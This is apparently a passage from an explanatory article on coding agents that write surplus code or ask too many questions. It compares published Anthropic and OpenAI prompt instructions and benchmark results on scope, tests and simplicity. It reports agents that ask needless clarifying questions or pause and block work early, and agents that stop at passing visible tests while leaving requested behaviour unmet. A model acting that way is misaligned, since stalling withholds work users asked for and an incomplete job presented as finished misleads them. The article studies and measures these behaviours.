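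The agent later told Lillich that its technical vocabulary had led it towards an overly elaborate design. That may be true, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The whole account describes only one project, so it can't show how often approval fails in this way.

A plan is easier to judge if it describes consequences the user would notice. Shihipar asks for plans that start with the decisions he is most likely to change, such as the structure of the data and anything users will see, and leave the mechanical changes to the end. In an unfamiliar area, he first has the model explain what he doesn't know about it. He also has the model quiz him on a finished change, and accepts the change only if he gets every answer right. A quiz would have come a day too late for Lillich, but it might have kept code he didn't understand out of the project.

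### Asking too much

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption, and that it may stop when the user expects it to continue. It also tends to ask questions that don't hold up its work. OpenAI gives no figures for these habits. On the Upwork tasks, where agents rarely succeed without asking, Astra had the highest success rate of the nine models, at 67%. But the same readiness to ask would annoy a user who only wanted a page to show the last five orders.

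Needless questions can be common. On HiL-Bench's programming tasks, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were relevant to a gap. The benchmark's score takes this into account by combining precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolve:

```
score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps with 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%.

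Encouraging a model to ask questions can increase both useful and unnecessary ones. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave models either a full issue or a summary and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never asked about a full issue, but it failed to ask about 81% of the summaries. With a more encouraging prompt, it failed to ask about only 9% of the summaries, but it also asked about 24% of the full issues. Under the assumed times above, the second prompt would save the user about 48 minutes on each vague one-day task. On ten-minute tasks, the user would lose more than a minute per task, whether the request was vague or clear.

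With a more forceful prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4 asked fewer needless questions (3%, down from 8%) and missed fewer necessary ones (18%, down from 44%). Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three wordings, so a prompt that works for one model may do nothing for another.

OpenAI offers several instructions that make Astra ask fewer questions. One is to infer what the user wants and lean towards action, and another is to treat phrases such as "can you" as requests to do the work. The instruction to prepare a concrete result first also forbids unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks. That could suppress a warning the user needs, such as the one in the benchmark task that correcting a typo might replace the load balancer.

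Anthropic has an autonomy instruction for Fable 5.1, for use in long unattended jobs, that is meant to keep the model from stopping to ask permission for work the user has already requested. It opens with a sentence saying that the user can't answer questions during the task, which Anthropic says accounts for much of the effect. Anthropic also warns that the instruction can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and advises customers to check for this on their own tasks.

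Anthropic recommends adding the instruction about materially different work alongside the statement that nobody can answer questions. The two are in tension, because the instruction tells the model when to check in. Customers who need certain confirmations can list them after the opening sentence. If a product's user is at the keyboard, the statement is false, and leaving it out lets the model ask a quick question early on.

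## Telling the model to keep it simple

Users can also tell the model what to leave out. Anthropic and OpenAI publish wording for this, which customers can add to a request or to a product's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every request). Separate instructions limit abstractions, defensive code, tests, searching, the scope of the change and the length of the reply.

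### What the instructions limit

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) warns that GPT-5.2 may write more code than a minimal design calls for. It suggests limiting the scope with the line "Implement EXACTLY and ONLY what the user requests." The guide offers this line for website interfaces, where the model might add components or invent colours. In the shop example, it would rule out the file `PAGINATION_FIX.md`.

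Anthropic's scope instruction for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers problems the model notices while working. The model should leave an unrelated bug alone and "report it as a follow-up in your summary". If the agent saw that the shop also sorts its orders wrongly, it would tell the owner in a sentence instead of making a second change for them to review. If a request is ambiguous, the model should choose the best-supported reading and not "build for the other readings as well".

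Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 includes an instruction against unnecessary abstractions, which says that "a one-shot operation usually doesn't need a helper". `ceil_divide` is exactly this kind of helper. The same instruction tells the model not to design for hypothetical future requirements, a habit Anthropic also reports in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

The Fable 5 instruction also forbids validation "for scenarios that cannot happen" and allows it only where data enters from users or outside systems. It would rule out both checks in the shop example, but would allow a check for zero if customers could choose the page size.

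Anthropic and OpenAI give different advice on when a model should write tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suggests "Do not write tests for reversible, low-impact changes that mirror the implementation." A test mirrors the implementation if it repeats the code's own formula, so it would pass even if the formula were wrong. The one-line fix is easy to undo, so Astra would probably not add a test. Anthropic's instruction for Fable 5.1 allows committed tests only if they were requested or the project already keeps tests for that kind of change, and then "roughly one focused test per stated behavior". Fable would therefore add a test for the team that requires one with every fix, but not for the owner who works alone.

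Both companies still let the model check its work. Fable 5.1 may use any scratch scripts, as long as they don't become permanent test files. Astra should complete the required checks and repeat them only after a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern. Testing `page_count` once with 45 orders and once with 40 would satisfy either instruction.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, a 2025 model that gathers context thoroughly by default, includes limits on searching. One rule ends the search when "You can name exact content to change." In the shop, the agent reaches that point when it reads the line with the rounding error. A stricter version sets "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls", after which the model reports its findings and asks whether to continue. One search and one file read would reach that limit, so an agent that opened the wrong file first would have to stop before it found the fault.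 OpenAI recommends pairing such limits with permission to answer "even if it might not be fully correct", which makes them easier to follow but openly gives up some accuracy.

Singh and Okcular set numerical limits on replies, such as two sentences to answer a simple yes-or-no question with a short explanation. Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5 begin "Lead with the outcome." Under them, the model should shorten a message by dropping details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, not by compressing the text into fragments. The shop's owner needs to read only that the list now shows all the orders and that the page count had been rounding down.

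### Same model, different instruction

Anthropic reports that, on Fable 5.1, its scope and test instruction greatly reduces unrequested extras and permanent tests without measurably changing how often the model succeeds. It gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks. Goel and colleagues' removal method would be a good way to check the claim, but they did not run the prompts they drafted to change the agents' behaviour.

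The most direct published test is in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its earlier code, but it can't see the previous conversation or the tests. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to extend the tool to other programming languages and more complicated searches.

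The ordinary prompt asks only for a program that fully solves the specification. The alternative, called anti_slop, also lists things to minimise, including "Trivial wrappers", abnormal defensive checks and "Extra comments that a human wouldn't add". The researchers measured verbosity as the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. They also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions:

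```
weight of a function = paths through it × √(lines of code)
erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths / weight of all functions
```

For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 160. If the rest of the program is ten small functions with 2 paths and 16 lines each, their weights total 80, and the erosion is 160 / 240, or 0.67. Erosion makes code harder to change, but a program can be badly eroded without containing unneeded code, so verbosity is the better guide to surplus code.

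The table gives each result with the ordinary prompt first and the anti_slop prompt second. A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one.

| Model | Stages solved | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2%, 11.2% | 0.46, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.42 | $0.66, $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7%, 9.2% | 0.33, 0.24 | 0.51, 0.28 | $0.72, $0.90 |
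| GPT-5.5 | 14.8%, 9.2% | 0.32, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.21 | $1.51, $1.68 |

The instruction cut verbosity by roughly a third, making GPT-5.5's code nearly as concise as that of 473 human-maintained projects, whose verbosity averaged 0.19, although those projects are mostly much older and larger. But the simpler code cost more to produce, so a run isn't necessarily shorter when the model writes less code.

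The share of solved stages fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.5, which solved 11 fewer stages. The benchmark results list one run per prompt for these models, and an early mistake can fail every later stage, so a few errors could account for all 11. When the researchers ignored the tests from earlier stages, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the instruction. The loss is therefore plausible but not well established.

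The instruction also didn't stop the code from getting worse as the agents extended it. The code started out better with the instruction, but only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last. In a long project, code apparently still needs occasional cleaning up, even when agents are told to keep it simple.

### When there is little to cut

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested adding a simplicity instruction to requests that were already precise. Their ordinary prompt included the file to change, the expected result, the test command and an instruction to stop when the tests passed. They added an instruction to begin with the failing test, avoid unrelated cleanup and "make the smallest sufficient change".

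Telling the models to keep it simple made little difference to five of six large open models on eight small tasks that the researchers had held back for confirmation. Their reasoning ranged from 3% shorter to 16% longer. The sixth model, GLM-5.2, reasoned half as much and succeeded just as often. The instruction didn't change how many tests the models ran or how many edits they made, presumably because the ordinary prompt already specified when to stop.

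There was more unnecessary work to cut in a harness that made Claude Sonnet 5 reason heavily by default. On five tasks, most of which had already been shown to trigger wasteful behaviour, adding an efficiency policy to the system prompt cut the average cost by 23%, and the agent still solved the task in all 15 runs. Adjusting the effort setting cut the average cost by 75%.

Instructions that demand thoroughness had larger effects. Asking the model to propose and compare several approaches multiplied its reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 without improving success. In Claude Code, an instruction to be certain beyond any doubt made Sonnet 5 produce about four times as many output tokens. A user whose standing instructions contain such a line will probably save more tokens by deleting it than by adding a request for simplicity.

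### The case that prompts barely help

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Refine After Generation* that asking a model for small patches hardly affects their size. They collected results from 28 coding systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025 and read each system's papers, reports and code to see whether it asked the model for minimal changes. They then compared the systems' working patches with the developers'.

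Systems with an explicit instruction to keep changes small changed 209% more lines than the developers, or about three times as many. Systems without one changed 191% more. Systems with only an implied instruction produced the smallest patches, changing 50% more lines than the developers.

Luo and colleagues describe these results as associations, not effects. A team whose agent writes huge patches has more reason to add an explicit instruction, which would make the instruction look useless even if it helped. The systems also used different models and methods. Those that repeatedly revised their patches changed 406% more lines than the developers, compared with 96% for those that didn't. The count also includes tests and scripts written to reproduce the bug. One system, Refact, edited such files in 200 of the 372 tasks it solved, so an agent could keep its fix small and still produce a large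 patch.

In another experiment by the same researchers, prompting clearly did shrink patches. They gave finished patches from four systems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the issue and the relevant code, and prompted it to make each patch more concise. SWE-agent's patches originally changed 691% more lines than the developers' patches, and the shortened versions changed 42% more. But the number of tasks they solved fell from 333 to 303 out of 500, and the other three systems each solved between 29 and 44 fewer tasks.

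Their own tool, RECAP, uses a smaller model trained to recover short developer patches from bloated versions, most of which were written by a stronger model. Across the four systems, RECAP reduced the average excess from 242% to 4%, while the change in solved tasks ranged from 4 fewer to 24 more. On SWE-agent's patches, it broke 19 working fixes and repaired 43 failed ones. It can do this because it may rewrite code as well as delete it, for example by replacing four nearly identical blocks with one loop.

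RECAP's training also shows that a model can learn to cut too much. After copying the short examples, the model solved an average of 276 tasks, down from 293 before training. A second phase, which taught it to prefer the developers' patches to its own attempts, raised the average to 332. RECAP starts only after the agent has finished, so it saves reviewing time but none of the agent's tokens. *TRIM* (2026) also works on finished patches, searching for the smallest part that still does the task.

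### Why the findings disagree

The studies disagree about size mostly because they make different kinds of comparisons. When Orlanski and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the prompt, the code became less verbose. Anthropic reports a similar effect, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote shorter patches when asked. The leaderboard comparison found no benefit, but it varied the model, the workflow and the instruction together, so it is much weaker evidence about the instruction's effect.

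The findings on success are harder to reconcile. Anthropic found no measurable loss, Orlanski and colleagues found an average drop of 2.4 points, and success fell by 6 to 9 points in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. One likely reason is that Sonnet 4.5 was shortening somebody else's patch from the supplied text, whereas an agent can run its code to check whether it has left out too much.

The tests may also matter. *SlopCodeBench* has hidden tests for errors and unusual inputs, but its prompt discourages extra defensive checks, so an agent could easily leave out a check that a test required. Anthropic's instruction addresses this risk by ending with "This is about extras only: implement every behavior the task asks for, completely." No published experiment has compared success rates with and without that sentence.

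Newer models may follow such instructions better, as Anthropic and OpenAI both say of their own. Results from the three GPT models are inconclusive, because GPT-5.5 reduced erosion the most with the anti_slop prompt but also lost the most solved stages. To separate the effect of the model from that of the wording, somebody would have to run the same instruction on Fable 5.1 and an older Claude model, with the same tasks and tests.

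On current evidence, telling a model to keep it simple can prevent much of the extra code it would otherwise write. The instruction should help more with a bare feature request, which leaves plenty of room for extras, than with a bug report that already names the file and the test.

### From lists of rules to the model's judgement

During 2026, Anthropic's general advice moved away from detailed rules. Its guide to Fable 5, a model released in June, says a short request for brevity works as well as naming every wordy habit. It also warns that reusable instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse.

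In July, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It had written many of the old rules to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models. For example, it banned comments by default because those models often wrote incorrect ones. The replacement for that rule begins "Write code that reads like the surrounding code". If the shop's other functions have no comments, the new `page_count` shouldn't have one either, but in a project full of detailed comments, it should.

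Anthropic also moved its instructions on code review and verification into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, so it no longer has to read them for a one-line fix. In the company's evaluations, the shorter prompt didn't harm performance, but the company hasn't said whether these changes affected the amount of unneeded code.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on similar advice that month from Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team. A user could tell Fable to write automated tests only for larger features, not for small copy or design changes, but Wu and Shihipar said it was better to let the model judge when to write them. Willison reports no measurements to support this advice. Leaving the decision to the model does avoid the problem with a fixed rule, which would not suit both the owner who works alone and the team that requires a test.

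Later in the year, however, Anthropic published its instruction of about 150 words on extras and tests for Fable 5.1. The company evidently still recommends detailed wording when it has seen a model repeat a particular mistake. Much of that wording refers the model to the project, for instance by telling it to match the size of neighbouring test files, which leaves room for judgement that a fixed limit doesn't.

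OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 describes an earlier case of the same change. The prompt for the code editor Cursor had told models to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information." This helped older models that had to be told to be thorough, but on small tasks it made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it already had. After Cursor's developers softened the wording, GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

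The wording of a simplicity instruction may matter less than what it asks for. Weinberger and Hozez tried five versions of their instruction on three models, and all five reduced reasoning to between 85% and 93% of the normal amount. Repeating the task's requirements in other words had almost no effect. Nobody has published a similar comparison of short and long instructions that measures surplus code.

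### When simplicity goes too far

An instruction to stop early can make an agent miss something it needed to read. Weinberger and Hozez gave Claude Sonnet 5 an ambiguous specification in a project where a separate file contained the missing requirements. The model passed the hidden tests in all five runs with the ordinary prompt, but failed them in three of five with the simplicity instruction, because it stopped after the visible tests passed and didn't open the requirements file.

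Ten runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the cause is fairly clear. The agent had instructions to stop "as soon as the acceptance criteria pass", and the visible tests for this task didn't cover all the criteria that mattered. Weinberger and Hozez recommend also requiring the agent to search the project whenever the specification is incomplete or ambiguous.

A model can also follow a limit too literally. In the benchmark task where correcting a typo might replace a load balancer, a budget of two tool calls could prevent the agent from discovering that risk. An instruction to make only the requested edit might also discourage the agent from warning the user, unless it says the agent may report problems it doesn't fix.

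Instructions to keep things simple can conflict with standing instructions. A user might ask for the smallest possible change in a project whose `AGENTS.md` file requires a test with every fix. OpenAI says unclear or conflicting guidance can make GPT-6 Astra pause and block work early, and advises customers to state that the user's request takes priority. GPT-5 instead uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the conflicting instructions. Anthropic says Claude can usually work out what the user meant, but has to think more carefully first.

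Contradictory instructions may add little work. When Weinberger and Hozez told the open models to be extremely thorough and also to finish as fast as possible, reasoning rose by only about 5%. Their tasks were small and came with a test command, so the models could still check whether they had finished. Directly conflicting instructions about whether to write a test are harder to ignore, because the agent has to either write one or not.

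The last danger is that the model leaves out part of what the user asked for. *SlopCodeBench* has a set of core tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows. With the anti_slop prompt, the share of stages that passed all the core tests fell by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points for each of the three GPT models. These drops are small, but they concern behaviour the user requested rather than extras.

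Anthropic's longer instructions for Fable 5.1 try to prevent this by telling the model not to narrow the request without telling the user. If one part is blocked, the model should complete the others and say what it left out. OpenAI similarly tells Astra not to settle for a partial solution to save time or tokens. A customer who adds such a line also needs to keep the limits on scope, because asking only for completeness could bring back some of the extras.

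Suppose the shop's page count is now correct, but the "next" link still disappears after page two, so the owner can't reach the last five orders. An instruction to change only `page_count` would leave the job unfinished. Anthropic's wording for Fable 5.1 allows the model to fix the link too, because it permits fixing an existing bug when the requested behaviour "cannot work without it".
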